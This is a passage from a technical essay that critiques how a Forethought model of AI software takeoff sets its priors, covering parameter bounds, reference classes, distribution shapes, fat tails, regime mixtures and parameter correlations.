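Some values are impossible whatever the evidence. The crowding exponent λ and the labour weight α both lie between 0 and 1, and so does their product p. Forethought stipulates 900 times as much research labour after automation, so the initial speed-up in progress can be at most 900, and only if crowding and computing power make no difference. If the AI systems are as good as the people they replace, the speed-up should also be at least 1.

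A range of 1 to 900 is safe, but it is far wider than Forethought's 2 to 32 and allows almost any opinion. The parameter r has no logical upper limit, because r = λα/β grows without bound as β, the drag of depletion, approaches zero.

Two arguments from physics are little help in estimating the effective limits on software. The first, which Forethought points out, is that nobody will ever get the thinking of a top expert out of a pocket calculator. That limits how little computing power could produce a given ability, whereas Forethought is estimating how much more ability the same computing power could produce. The second is Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. It limits what a chip can do with a joule, not what a learning algorithm can do with a given number of operations.

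### Ranges from other fields

A modeler can also look at a reference class, a set of cases that resemble the unknown one. For r, the obvious class is other fields of research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fits the same equation to several of them. It estimates r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 0.25 for the productivity of the whole US economy. For computer vision, its 90% interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42.

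Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research productivity was falling everywhere they looked. In their best-known example, doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. These figures imply a high r despite the falling productivity. Density doubled about every two years, or roughly twenty times in four decades, while the number of researchers doubled only a little over four times. Dividing twenty by four gives an r of about 5.

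So the reference class stretches from 0.25 to 5, a factor of twenty, and both ends lie outside Forethought's range. How seriously to take the ends depends on two choices that the data do not settle:

- **What counts as output.** Erdil and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether to use a measure of efficiency, its logarithm or its exponential. Someone who thinks a chip's usefulness grows with the square root of its transistor count would get 2.5 for chips instead of 5.
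- **What counts as input.** In a young field, the number of people working on the leading systems grows much faster than the number working on the subject in general. The narrow count therefore gives a lower r.

The error bars on a single case can mislead too. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the US productivity data, they estimated r at 0.245 with a standard error of 17.4. When they kept only the resampled fits in which more research speeds up progress, the standard error fell to 0.056. That assumption is sensible, but the data alone only weakly support it.

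*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from returns of about 1.25, taken from Erdil and colleagues, and allows about one order of magnitude of uncertainty in its version of β. If we centre that uncertainty on the model's default and hold the other exponent fixed, r runs from 0.4 to 4, which is very close to Forethought's range. The agreement gives little support to either range, because both models start from the same group's estimates and both widths are round numbers chosen by judgment.

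#### A worked example from AI timelines

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson built a range from reference classes more deliberately. He wanted a prior for when AI would be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. His most important unknown was the chance that the first year of serious research would succeed. Laplace's rule, the standard "uninformative" choice, sets this at 50% and implies a 91% chance of success within ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious research project.

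Few people have an intuition about whether the right figure is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. Davidson got around this by asking what each figure implies over longer periods. In his preferred setup, if the first-year chance is 1/N, the chance of success within n years is

n / (N + n − 1)

At 1 in 300, this gives a 25% chance within a century, and one can compare that with the record of other sciences. Davidson listed several reference classes, derived a constraint from each and judged how relevant each was:

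| Reference class | First-year chance of success | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3,000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | most informative |
| High-impact technologies under development in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter version | weakly informative |
| Past technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
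| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

The constraint in the second row comes from a consistency check. If the same method gave every technology now under development a high chance of success, it would predict far more breakthroughs per decade than anyone expects.

Davidson settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. He used no formula to combine the rows and relied heavily on his own judgment. The lower end is stricter than any of the four classes requires, and the upper end excludes the optimistic estimate from the class he trusted most. He called all the arguments fairly weak and thought that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. The method lets a critic see which row to dispute. For example, someone who thinks mathematical conjectures are irrelevant can delete that row and see that the range still holds.

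### A chain of adjustments: the median of r

Another approach is to start from the nearest available measurement and correct it for each known difference. Forethought gets its median for r this way. It starts from computer-vision data, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers, and then makes five adjustments.

More efficient training also produces more capable models, because a developer can use the saved compute for a bigger training run. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that each doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of AI workers, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Forethought uses 2, which raises r to 2.8. Improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, raise r to 4.

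The remaining adjustments lower r. Computing power for experiments stops growing in this scenario, which brings r down to 3. Researchers also lose the easy discoveries that used to come with each new scale of hardware. Forethought estimates this effect by comparing two estimates of progress in image recognition. A method that holds the level of performance fixed gives a doubling time of 16 months, compared with 9 months in the original data, which reduces r to about 1.7 (3 × 9/16). Finally, software will be closer to its limits by the time full automation arrives. If r falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude of software improvement and reaches zero after ten, an improvement of three orders of magnitude by 2030 lowers r by 0.5, to 1.2.

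The final value of r is close to its starting value only because large corrections nearly cancel. The upward corrections multiply r by 2.9 and the downward ones multiply it by 0.3.

The last step is especially uncertain. In an earlier version of the chain, posted in an online discussion, Davidson calculated a loss of 1.02 and then reduced it to about 0.5 by judgment. The published version assumes half as much progress by 2030 and gets 0.5 directly. The full 1.02 would have left r at about 0.7, below the acceleration threshold. The step also depends on the distance to the limits, which is itself a guess. If the limits are six orders of magnitude away instead of ten, the same calculation gives an r of 0.85, and if they are sixteen away, it gives 1.4.

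#### Giving each step its own uncertainty

Forethought divides and multiplies its estimate of 1.2 by 3 to get a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The factor of 3 does not come from the steps that led to 1.2, but we can check it against them by giving each step a 90% range. Erdil and colleagues provide a range for the starting value, the two sources for the capability step provide one for that step, and Davidson's earlier version gave 1 to 2 for the post-training step. Nobody has published ranges for the downward steps, so we can assume that each runs from no effect to the same correction applied twice.

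| Step | Multiplier | r after the step | Illustrative 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-vision estimate | – | 1.4 | 0.82 to 2.42 (for r itself) |
| Better training gives more capable AI | 2 | 2.8 | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| Improvements after training | 1.45 | 4 | 1 to 2 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 0.75 | 3 | 0.56 to 1 |
| Fixed scale of hardware | 0.56 | 1.7 | 0.32 to 1 |
| Software closer to its limits | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.49 to 1 |

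If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, because some will be too high and others too low. Their combined half-width on a logarithmic scale is the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths. This comes to a factor of 2.7 either way, so the 90% range for r is 0.44 to 3.2. The middle 90% of Forethought's log-uniform prior covers almost exactly the same range, so the factor of 3 is about right on these assumptions.

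The assumptions are generous, however. The same person judged every step, and someone too optimistic about one may be too optimistic about the rest. r would be 12 with every step at the top of its range and 0.12 with every step at the bottom. The two steps about computing power may also overlap, since both correct for a stock of chips that stops growing. Dropping the smaller of them would raise the median to 1.6.

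More importantly, the chain has no step for the biggest change, from research by people to research by AI. Suppose this change leaves the median the same but adds its own error, with a 90% range of a factor of three either way. The 90% range for r then widens to 0.27 to 5.3. If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, the chance that r is above 3.6 is 11%, while Forethought's prior puts that chance at zero.

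### Adding end points: the distance to effective limits

Forethought estimates how far human learning is from the effective limits of software by listing seven ways learning could become more efficient and giving each a low and a high value.

| Source of improvement over human learning | Gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More data than a person can take in during a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
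| More of the learning time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
| Extending the differences between more and less able people | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
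| Total of the low and of the high ends | | 4 to 14 |

Adding the ends of the ranges in this way assumes that all seven gains are low together or high together. If the gains are independent and each is uniform on a log scale, the chance that all seven fall in the top tenth of their ranges is one in ten million.

In the independent case, the variances add. A uniform distribution of width w has a variance of w²/12. The widths in the last column are 4, 0.5, 2, 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and their squares add up to 24, so the total has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Its mean is 9, so its 90% range is about 6.7 to 11.3 orders of magnitude, less than half as wide as 4 to 14.

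Complete independence is also too strong an assumption, because the same people guessed all seven numbers. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the 90% range would be about 5.3 to 12.7.

Forethought described 14 as extremely high, saw some risk that the list counts the same gains more than once, and lowered the high end to 10 while leaving the low end at 4. Double counting is a danger, since "better teaching material" and "more relevant material" plainly overlap. But overlap inflates the low end too, so it is a reason to lower the whole range. Lowering only the high end moves the middle from 9 to 7 and leaves a range that includes values the seven guesses make very unlikely. If the factors are independent, the guesses imply that about a quarter of the probability lies above 10 and almost none lies below 5.

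The first row accounts for two-thirds of the variance. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a language model should train on about twenty words or word fragments per parameter. The row applies this rule to a brain with about 10^14 synapses and perhaps 10^9 moments of experience in thirty years. Forethought acknowledges that brains may scale quite differently. Better evidence on this row would narrow the total more than evidence on the other six combined.

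The row for a better learning algorithm is close to a catch-all, and the argument includes no reason for the gain to stop at 30. Forethought accepts that it could plausibly be larger. Raising the high end to 3,000 would raise the sum of the high ends from 14 to 16 and the top of the independent 90% range from 11.3 to 12.7.

Forethought does the same kind of addition again when it adds the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between the first fully automated AI researchers and human learning, which gives the range of 6 to 16 used in the simulation. If the two gaps were independent and uniformly distributed, the chance of a total above 15 would be 2%, compared with 10% under the simulation's prior.

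### Asking experts

The lowest and highest answers from a survey can be too narrow to use as bounds. Forethought's five AI researchers, for example, gave answers from 2 to 20 for the speed-up in all AI progress. On average, the range of n answers covers only (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the population they come from. For five answers this is two-thirds, so a sixth researcher would have about a one in three chance of falling outside the range. The range also measures how much the researchers disagree, not how uncertain they are. Five people who had all read the same forecast might agree closely and all be wrong.

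Forethought doubled such answers to convert them to software progress, which turned a range of 2 to 20 into 4 to 40. It then chose 2 to 32 to be conservative. Caution may be desirable in a headline figure, but when it is built into a bound, readers can't tell how much of the lower bound of 2 reflects what Forethought believes and how much reflects caution.

Erdil and colleagues also warn against setting a prior using intuitions that came from knowing the data, then updating it on the same data. This counts the evidence twice and makes the result too narrow. They recommend starting with a wide prior and adding any further reasons separately.

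#### People's ranges are too narrow

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa tested how often ranges like these contain the truth by asking students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. About 40% of the answers fell outside the ranges, when only 2% should have. Feedback roughly halved that share, but it was still far too high.

Professional experience does not stop people from setting their ranges too narrow. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,000 stock-market forecasts from financial executives over ten years. The executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. They could check their forecasts against the market every year, while a takeoff modeler gets no feedback.

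Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. People did much better when they judged the low and high values separately instead of naming a range in one go, and this method is easy to copy.

### What a bound means

Bounds are useful only if the modeler says how likely the parameter is to fall outside them. "Between 0.4 and 3.6" could mean that r cannot fall outside that range, or that it has a 10% or a 20% chance of doing so. Forethought labels its figures "lower bound" and "upper bound", and its simulation draws only values between them, so they are absolute limits in the model. But Forethought justifies them only with a median and a round factor of 3, which is no reason to think 3.7 is impossible.

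If the log-uniform shape stays the same, the alternatives look like this:

| Meaning of "0.4 to 3.6" | Values the prior should cover | Chance that r is above 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limits | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0% |
| Middle 90% | 0.35 to 4.1 | 5% |
| Middle 80% | 0.30 to 4.7 | 10% |
| Middle 50% | 0.13 to 10.8 | 25% |

The last row is there because, on the psychological evidence, a range someone sincerely calls an 80% or 90% interval may contain the truth only about half the time.

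The error compounds across parameters. Suppose all four ranges in the model are 80% intervals and misses are independent. The chance that all four true values lie inside their ranges is then 0.8⁴, or 41%. A simulation that treats the ranges as absolute limits would leave out the more likely case, in which at least one value lies outside. With 90% intervals, the chance that all four lie inside rises to 66%.

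Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy handles this better by giving two ranges, so readers can see both which values he favours and which others he would consider. He favoured a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, and said that values below 1/3,000 or above 1/50 would be hard to justify. If the count starts in 1956, the narrower range gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of success by 2036, and the wider one gives 0.5% to 12%.

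### Why widening everything is a poor remedy

Widening every range to correct for ranges that are too narrow can make some of them include implausible values. Taken literally, the worst of Soll and Klayman's results would mean making every range two and a half times as wide. For r, on a log scale, the factor of 3 would become a factor of about 16, and the range would run from 0.08 to 19. The highest value from any field mentioned above is about 5, while an r of 19 means that doubling cumulative research makes software about 500,000 times better.

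Other parameters would take impossible values. The initial speed-up would range from 0.25 to 256, and at the low end, handing research to human-level AI would cut the pace of progress to a quarter. The parameter p would range up to 1.7, with about 15% of draws above its logical maximum of 1. The range for the distance to effective limits would start below zero.

Widening the range for r also changes the forecast, even though the modeler has learned nothing new. As the range grows around a fixed median, the chance of acceleration moves towards 50%, here falling from 58% to 53%. The chance that r exceeds 3.6 rises from zero to 30%, and high values of r are the ones that produce very fast takeoff. Widening also doesn't correct a wrong median, and several steps in deriving the median of 1.2 could have introduced an error.

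It is better to widen a specific part of the estimate for a stated reason. For r, the missing step from human to AI researchers needs this most. Allowing for a threefold error there gave a 90% range of 0.27 to 5.3, close to the range of about 0.25 to 5 across the fields economists have measured. The close match is partly luck, because the threefold error is a guess and the fields are an odd mixture. Still, the two methods share little evidence, and both support a 90% interval of about a factor of four either side of 1.2 rather than absolute limits at a factor of three.

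## Choosing between log-uniform, lognormal and normal shapes

Once a modeler has a scale and a rough range, the shape of the prior determines how much probability falls in the middle of the range, near its ends and beyond them. For r, the returns to software research, the shape has little effect on the chance that progress accelerates. It matters much more for the chance of extreme values, and most for averages.

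### What each shape claims

A log-uniform prior has hard edges and no preferred value between them. The edges are essential because a log-uniform distribution from zero to infinity would have infinite total probability. Lacki describes an argument by the physicist Max Tegmark that provides no basis for choosing the lower edge. There are about 10^21 rocky planets in the part of the universe we can see, so other intelligent life probably exists there if the chance of intelligence arising on a planet is above 10^−21. A log-uniform prior that starts at 10^−100 gives a 21% probability that the chance is above this threshold, while one that starts at 10^−1,000 gives 2%.

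On a log scale, a lognormal prior peaks at its median and falls smoothly on either side without reaching zero. It suits an estimate built by multiplying uncertain terms, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and the sum of several independent errors tends towards a bell curve whatever the shape of each one. Forethought's median of 1.2 for r came from five successive adjustments, four of them multiplications, so a lognormal is a natural way to describe its errors.

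A normal prior treats errors of the same absolute size as equally likely in either direction. With a median of 1.2, it gives r = 0 the same density as r = 2.4, and it allows negative values. In the Davidson–Houlden equations, a negative r requires a negative β, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. At r = −0.5 and p = 0.3, each doubling takes 0.54 times as long as the one before, compared with 0.86 times at r = 3.6. If a modeler kept the negative draws to represent cases where research achieves nothing, those draws would instead produce the fastest takeoffs.

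### What maximum entropy recommends

The principle of maximum entropy is the best-known rule for turning limited information into a shape. The entropy of a distribution with density g is

−∫ g(x) ln g(x) dx

and it is larger when the probability is more spread out. The modeler lists what is known and then, among all the distributions that agree with the list, picks the one with the largest entropy. Any other choice would add information that the modeler doesn't have. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, presented the principle as one step towards making priors less arbitrary.

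Measurement scientists now use it routinely. The international committee that writes guidance on measurement uncertainty, JCGM (2008), considers it particularly useful for quantities that nobody has measured. These are some of the shapes it assigns, with their equivalents for someone who applies the rule to the logarithm of a quantity:

| What the modeler knows | Shape | Same rule applied to the logarithm |
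|---|---|---|
| A lower and an upper limit | uniform | log-uniform |
| Limits that are themselves inexact | uniform with sloping edges | log-uniform with sloping edges |
| A best estimate and its standard uncertainty | normal | lognormal |
| A best estimate of a quantity that cannot be negative | exponential | does not apply, since a logarithm can be negative |

Each shape has the largest entropy only under its own conditions. For the same standard deviation σ, a normal distribution has an entropy of 1.42 + ln σ and a uniform one has 1.24 + ln σ. If both must stay between the same two limits, the uniform distribution has the larger entropy. Applying the maximum entropy principle also requires choosing a scale first, because the entropy of r differs from the entropy of log r.

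The argument for a log-uniform prior therefore holds only if the modeler knows the limits and nothing else. NIST, the American standards agency, recommends a uniform distribution when the value is effectively certain to lie between the limits. Forethought's range for r does not meet that condition, because its limits are the median multiplied and divided by 3. A central estimate with a margin of error is closer to the third row of the table, where the recommended shape is lognormal.

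According to *The probability distribution of a quantity with given mean and variance* (2009), the recommendation of a normal distribution holds only when the range of possible values is unknown, and it is usually known. This counts against a normal prior on r, which cannot be negative, but not against one on log r, which can take any value. The known range also matters a little for p, the parameter for diminishing returns to parallel labour, which cannot exceed 1. A lognormal with Forethought's median of 0.3 and the same 90th percentile puts only 0.3% of its probability above 1, so one can discard the draws that exceed it.

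A modeler often has only a median and a percentile or two. No distribution that fits just these has the largest entropy, because spreading the probability above the highest percentile further out always increases the entropy. A modeler whose only estimate is "about 1.2, with a one in ten chance of more than 2.9" therefore cannot use maximum entropy to choose between a log-uniform and a lognormal prior. They have to add either a limit or a standard deviation, and they need a reason for it.

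#### Soft edges and sums

The second row of the table is a useful compromise for someone who believes r has limits but is unsure of their exact values. Suppose each limit could be off by a factor of 1.5. JCGM's sampling method, applied to log r, draws a lower limit between 0.27 and 0.6, sets the upper limit so that the median stays at 1.2, and then draws r between the two. The chance that r is above 1 and the 90th percentile barely change, going from 58% to 59% and from 2.89 to 2.84 respectively. But the chance that r is above 3.6 rises from zero to 3.7%.

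How a range was constructed sometimes determines the shape of its distribution. For example, the distance to effective limits is the sum of two gaps, one of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude and the other of 4 to 10. If both are uniform and independent, their sum has a trapezoidal distribution under JCGM's rule, flat between 10 and 12 and sloping down to zero at 6 and 16. Its central 90% runs from about 7.5 to 14.5, compared with 6.5 to 15.5 for the uniform distribution in Forethought's simulation.

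### The three shapes compared on r

To compare the three shapes fairly, we can give them all a median of 1.2 and the same 90th percentile. For Forethought's log-uniform prior, the 90th percentile is 0.4 × 9^0.9, or 2.89. The 90th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so the normal prior needs a standard deviation of (2.89 − 1.2)/1.28 = 1.32. The logarithm of a lognormal variable is normally distributed, so the lognormal prior needs a standard deviation of ln(2.89/1.2)/1.28 = 0.69 on the log scale.

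| Shape | Below 0 | Above 1 | Above 2.4 | Above 3.6 | Above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 0% | 58% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Lognormal | 0% | 60% | 16% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Normal | 18% | 56% | 18% | 3.4% | 0.2% |

The chance of acceleration varies by only four percentage points across the three shapes, whereas the choice of scale moved it between 32.5% and 81%. All three shapes have half their probability above 1.2, so the chance of acceleration can differ only through the probability between 1 and 1.2. That probability is 8% for the log-uniform, 10% for the lognormal and 6% for the normal. This close agreement depends on the median of 1.2 being near the threshold of 1.

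The normal prior puts 18% of its probability below zero and is unusable until the modeler corrects this. Discarding the negative draws and sampling again raises the median from 1.2 to 1.5 and the chance of acceleration from 56% to 68%, a bigger change than switching to either of the other shapes. Refitting the truncated curve to restore the median of 1.2 and the 90th percentile of 2.89 avoids this shift and gives a 57% chance of acceleration. But the refitted curve peaks at an r of about 0.1, which makes nearly worthless research the most plausible single case, and nobody in this debate believes that.

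The shapes differ more further out in the tail. The lognormal gives a 1.9% chance that r is above 5 (roughly the figure for computer chips), about nine times the chance under the normal. It gives a 0.1% chance that r is above 10, while the normal gives practically none. Between 2.4 and 3.6, however, the log-uniform has more of the probability than the lognormal, 18% compared with 10%, because all of its probability has to fit within hard bounds.

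How much a long tail matters for takeoff depends on how high values affect the model's output. However large r becomes, each doubling takes at least 2^−p times as long as the last, which is 0.81 at p = 0.3. The factor is already 0.86 at r = 3.6 and falls only to 0.83 at r = 10, so a long tail on r makes the acceleration last longer but hardly makes it sharper. The effect of the initial speed-up has no such limit, since doubling it makes the whole takeoff twice as fast. Forethought's prior excludes speed-ups above 32, but a lognormal with the same median (8) and 90th percentile gives them a 5.5% chance.

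For r, the lognormal is better justified because it matches how the estimate was made and does not treat a round number as a hard limit. The log-uniform is simpler and gives nearly the same chance of acceleration, but anyone who uses it should not present its zero probability above 3.6 as a finding.

### Medians and means

Forethought's prior for the initial speed-up has a median of 8 and a mean of (32 − 2)/ln 16, or 10.8. The mean is higher because a log-uniform distribution is skewed to the right on the ordinary scale. A quarter of draws fall between 16 and 32, and they account for 53% of the mean. With the lognormal described above, the mean rises to 11.6, and the 5.5% of draws above 32 account for 23% of it.

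The mean also depends on whether one describes the quantity as a speed-up or as the length of the first doubling, while the median doesn't. The median speed-up of 8 corresponds to the median first doubling of 11.4 days. But the mean speed-up is 10.8, while the mean first doubling is 15.4 days, which corresponds to a speed-up of only 5.9. A modeler could correctly report either mean from the same prior.

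Confusing the mean with the median can reverse a conclusion. In the maximum-entropy table, the best estimate is the mean of the exponential distribution. With an exponential prior on r, entering 1.2 as the best estimate gives a median of 0.83 and a 43% chance of acceleration. If 1.2 was meant as the median, the chance should be 56%.

A prior with an unbounded tail can make an average infinite. The gain from doubling cumulative research, 2^r, is 2.3 at the median r and averages 3.4 under the log-uniform prior. Its average is infinite under the lognormal prior because 2^r eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks. For the lognormal prior in the comparison, this happens once r exceeds about 7.

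A Monte Carlo simulation would hide the problem because it always produces a finite number, but running it for longer makes that number less stable. In 10,000 draws, the largest r will typically be about 16. Its 2^r is about 65,000, so that one draw adds 6.5 to the average. In a million draws, the largest r will be about 33, and the average will probably run into the thousands.

### Weitzman's argument

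The best-known version of this problem comes from climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) models the growth of future consumption as normally distributed, with a standard deviation that society has to estimate from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the standard deviations that the observations allow gives Student's t-distribution, which looks almost the same as the normal in the middle but has tails that shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre.

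The harm grows faster than the probability falls. In the usual economic models, the value of one more unit of consumption rises exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls. Multiplying this value by the probability of each outcome and summing over all outcomes gives infinity, for any finite number of observations. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. More data do not remove the problem, because disasters are too rare for us to learn much about the tail.

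The first step of the argument applies to r. Uncertainty about a prior's width mainly affects its tails. Suppose a modeler is unsure whether the log standard deviation of 0.69 is right, and thinks it equally likely to be half as large or one and a half times as large. The chance that r is above 1 rises slightly, from 60% to 64%, while the chance that it is above 10 rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

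Weitzman made his result finite by assuming that consumption cannot fall below a floor, which he tied to what people will pay to reduce a risk of death. If the value of a life is 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. The expected harm then depends heavily on the value of a life, which nobody knows well. He argued that cutting off the tail anywhere else has the same problem.

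Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that fat tails are not enough to produce the result. If consumption is lognormal with a known mean and variance, the same economic models give a finite answer. An infinite answer requires both a fat enough tail and harm that grows without limit. Nordhaus found the second assumption unrealistic because it implies that a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that the asteroid exists. He also found that past collapses in consumption did not have a fat enough tail.

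He suggested that a planner who ignores earthquakes rarer than one in a hundred years could repeat the analysis with a cutoff of one in a thousand, then one in ten thousand, and see whether the best policy stops changing. A takeoff modeler can run the same test by moving the prior's cutoff further and further out.

Forecasts of the form "a 57% chance of three years' progress in one year" will pass this test, because removing the 5.5% of the lognormal that lies above 3.6 cannot change the probability of any outcome by more than 5.5 percentage points. Averages may fail it. In Forethought's model, the effective limits keep software finite, much as Weitzman's floor keeps harm finite, and the average likewise depends on where those limits are set. The median distance to the limits is 11 orders of magnitude, a 10^11-fold improvement, but the average improvement available is about 4 × 10^14-fold.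 Moving the upper bound from 16 to 17 orders of magnitude would multiply that average by nine. Anyone who needs an expected benefit or loss from takeoff should therefore say where the tail ends and why.

### Mixtures

All the shapes so far assume a single process whose strength is uncertain. Forethought acknowledges that its model leaves out the chance that current methods stop yielding progress soon after AI takes over the research, and the chance that superhuman AI finds a radically different way to make progress. Because the model assumes smooth trends, Forethought expects it to understate both tails.

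Widening a lognormal is a poor way to include these cases because the distribution is symmetric on the log scale. Someone who thinks there is a 15% chance of a stall, with r below 0.2, would need a lognormal so wide that it also gave a 15% chance of r above 7.2. A mixture avoids this by giving each regime its own probability and distribution. Each simulation run first draws a regime and then draws parameters from that regime's distribution.

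The overall probability of an outcome is the average of its probabilities in the separate regimes, weighted by how likely each regime is. Suppose that a stalled paradigm never produces three years of progress in one year and a new paradigm always produces at least ten. With invented weights, Forethought's results become:

| Smooth trends | Stalled paradigm | New paradigm | At least 3 years in one | At least 10 years in one |
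|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 57% | 18% |
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 51% | 19% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 56% | 24% |
| 80% | 5% | 15% | 61% | 29% |

The ten-year figure depends mainly on the weight given to a new paradigm. Each percentage point moved from the smooth model to a new paradigm raises the figure by 0.8 points, while each point moved to a stall lowers it by less than 0.2. The weight on a new paradigm matters even more for more extreme outcomes. Forethought says that 30 years of progress in one year would take about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement, or a new paradigm. Its simulation stops at 16 orders of magnitude, so it gives this outcome zero probability whatever the shape of the other priors. In a mixture, all of the probability of this outcome therefore comes from the new paradigm.

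Data cannot pin down the weights either, and a modeler can easily count the same possibility twice. The historical data behind r come from years when researchers introduced new architectures and training methods, so the estimate of r already reflects ordinary changes of technique. The extra regime should cover only larger changes.

If a modeler has no idea how fast progress would be under a new paradigm, it is better to give a range than to invent a distribution. With 15% on a stall and 5% on a new paradigm, the chance of ten years' progress in one year ranges from 14%, if the new paradigm never produces it, to 19%, if it always does.

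## Deciding which parameters move together

A simulation also requires assumptions about which parameter values tend to occur together. A modeler who draws every parameter separately assumes that learning one value would reveal nothing about the others. This assumption, called independence, is as much a judgment as the priors are, and it matters most for extreme outcomes.

Suppose a model multiplies two lognormal factors, each with a log standard deviation of 0.69, the width that fitted r, the returns to software research. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 to 1 (exactly in step). If ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the factors, the logarithm of their product has a variance of

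σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

| Correlation | Product above 2 times its median | Above 5 times | Above 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 0 | 24% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 27% | 7% | 1.9% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 10% | 3.5% |

The median of the product is the same in every row. A correlation of 0.7 makes a tenfold surprise about four times as likely as under independence, while a correlation of −0.7 almost rules it out. The effect grows with the number of factors. With three, the chance of a tenfold surprise is 2.7% if they are independent and 11% if every pair has a correlation of 0.7. If the model divides one factor by the other, the effect reverses, so a positive correlation makes extremes rarer.

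Parameters can move together because their definitions share a component, because one event changes them all, or because the modeler made the same mistake in estimating each.

### A component that several parameters share

In the Forethought model, α is the weight of research labour against computing power. It enters r, which equals λα/β, and p, the parameter for diminishing returns to parallel labour, which equals λα. It also enters the formula that Forethought uses as one estimate of the initial speed-up, 30^(λα) × 30^α. Here is what happens when α changes and the other two exponents stay at their medians, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25:

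| α | Initial speed-up | p | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 0.7 | 45 | 0.42 | 1.68 |

If labour matters more than chips, automating labour gives a bigger initial jump and progress then accelerates, whereas if chips matter more, the jump is small and progress slows down. The simulation draws the speed-up, r and p independently, so it often combines a small jump with strong acceleration, or a large jump with a slowdown, which no single value of α can produce.

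Running the model's equations for one year, with effective limits at their median distance, gives these amounts of AI progress:

| | r = 0.72, p = 0.18 | r = 1.68, p = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed-up of 5** | 1.7 years | about 8 years |
| **Speed-up of 45** | about 4 years | about 9 years |

Suppose α is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. Then only the 1.7-year and nine-year outcomes can occur, so the chance of at least three years of progress is 50%. Independent draws would make all four outcomes equally likely and raise that chance to 75%, but halve the chance of the fastest outcome. Ignoring a positive correlation can therefore make a moderately fast takeoff look too likely and an extreme one too unlikely.

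The real correlation is much weaker than in this example, because α is only one source of uncertainty. If α is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, it accounts for about 15% of the variance in log r under Forethought's prior, and about 60% of the variance in the log of the speed-up. If everything else is independent, the correlation between these two logs is the square root of 0.15 × 0.6, or 0.3.

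### Forethought's case for independent draws

Forethought defends drawing r and p, instead of the more basic quantities λα and β, by arguing that the best evidence bears on r itself. Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth of software by the growth of research inputs. If that evidence shows that r is 2 and the simulation draws a high value for λα, β must also be high to keep r at 2. Forethought calls its procedure tentative, but expects a more sophisticated one to make little difference compared with the uncertainty about the parameter values.

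The procedure calculates β as p/r, so β can range from 0.04 (0.15/3.6) to 1.5 (0.6/0.4). Doubling the level of software cuts the pace that a fixed research effort can sustain by 3% at the low end of that range and by 65% at the high end. Those extremes are rare, but the middle 95% of draws runs from about 0.06 to 1. A modeler who has views about how fast ideas run out should check whether that range is believable.

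Drawing two quantities independently usually creates a correlation somewhere else. When r and p are independent, p and β have a correlation of 0.53 on a log scale. A modeler could instead draw p and β independently, with β between 0.17 and 0.375 so that r keeps its range of 0.4 to 3.6, but r and p would then have a correlation of 0.86. Takeoff would be faster at both ends of r's range, because high values of r would come with high values of p, which sharpen the acceleration, and low values of r with low values of p, which soften the slowdown.

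So the choice depends on which quantity the evidence constrains, and Forethought's reply is right in principle. But the historical evidence constrains r directly only if computing power for experiments was effectively constant. In the model's equations, when software grows steadily,

software growth = (λ/β) × [α × labour growth + (1 − α) × compute growth]

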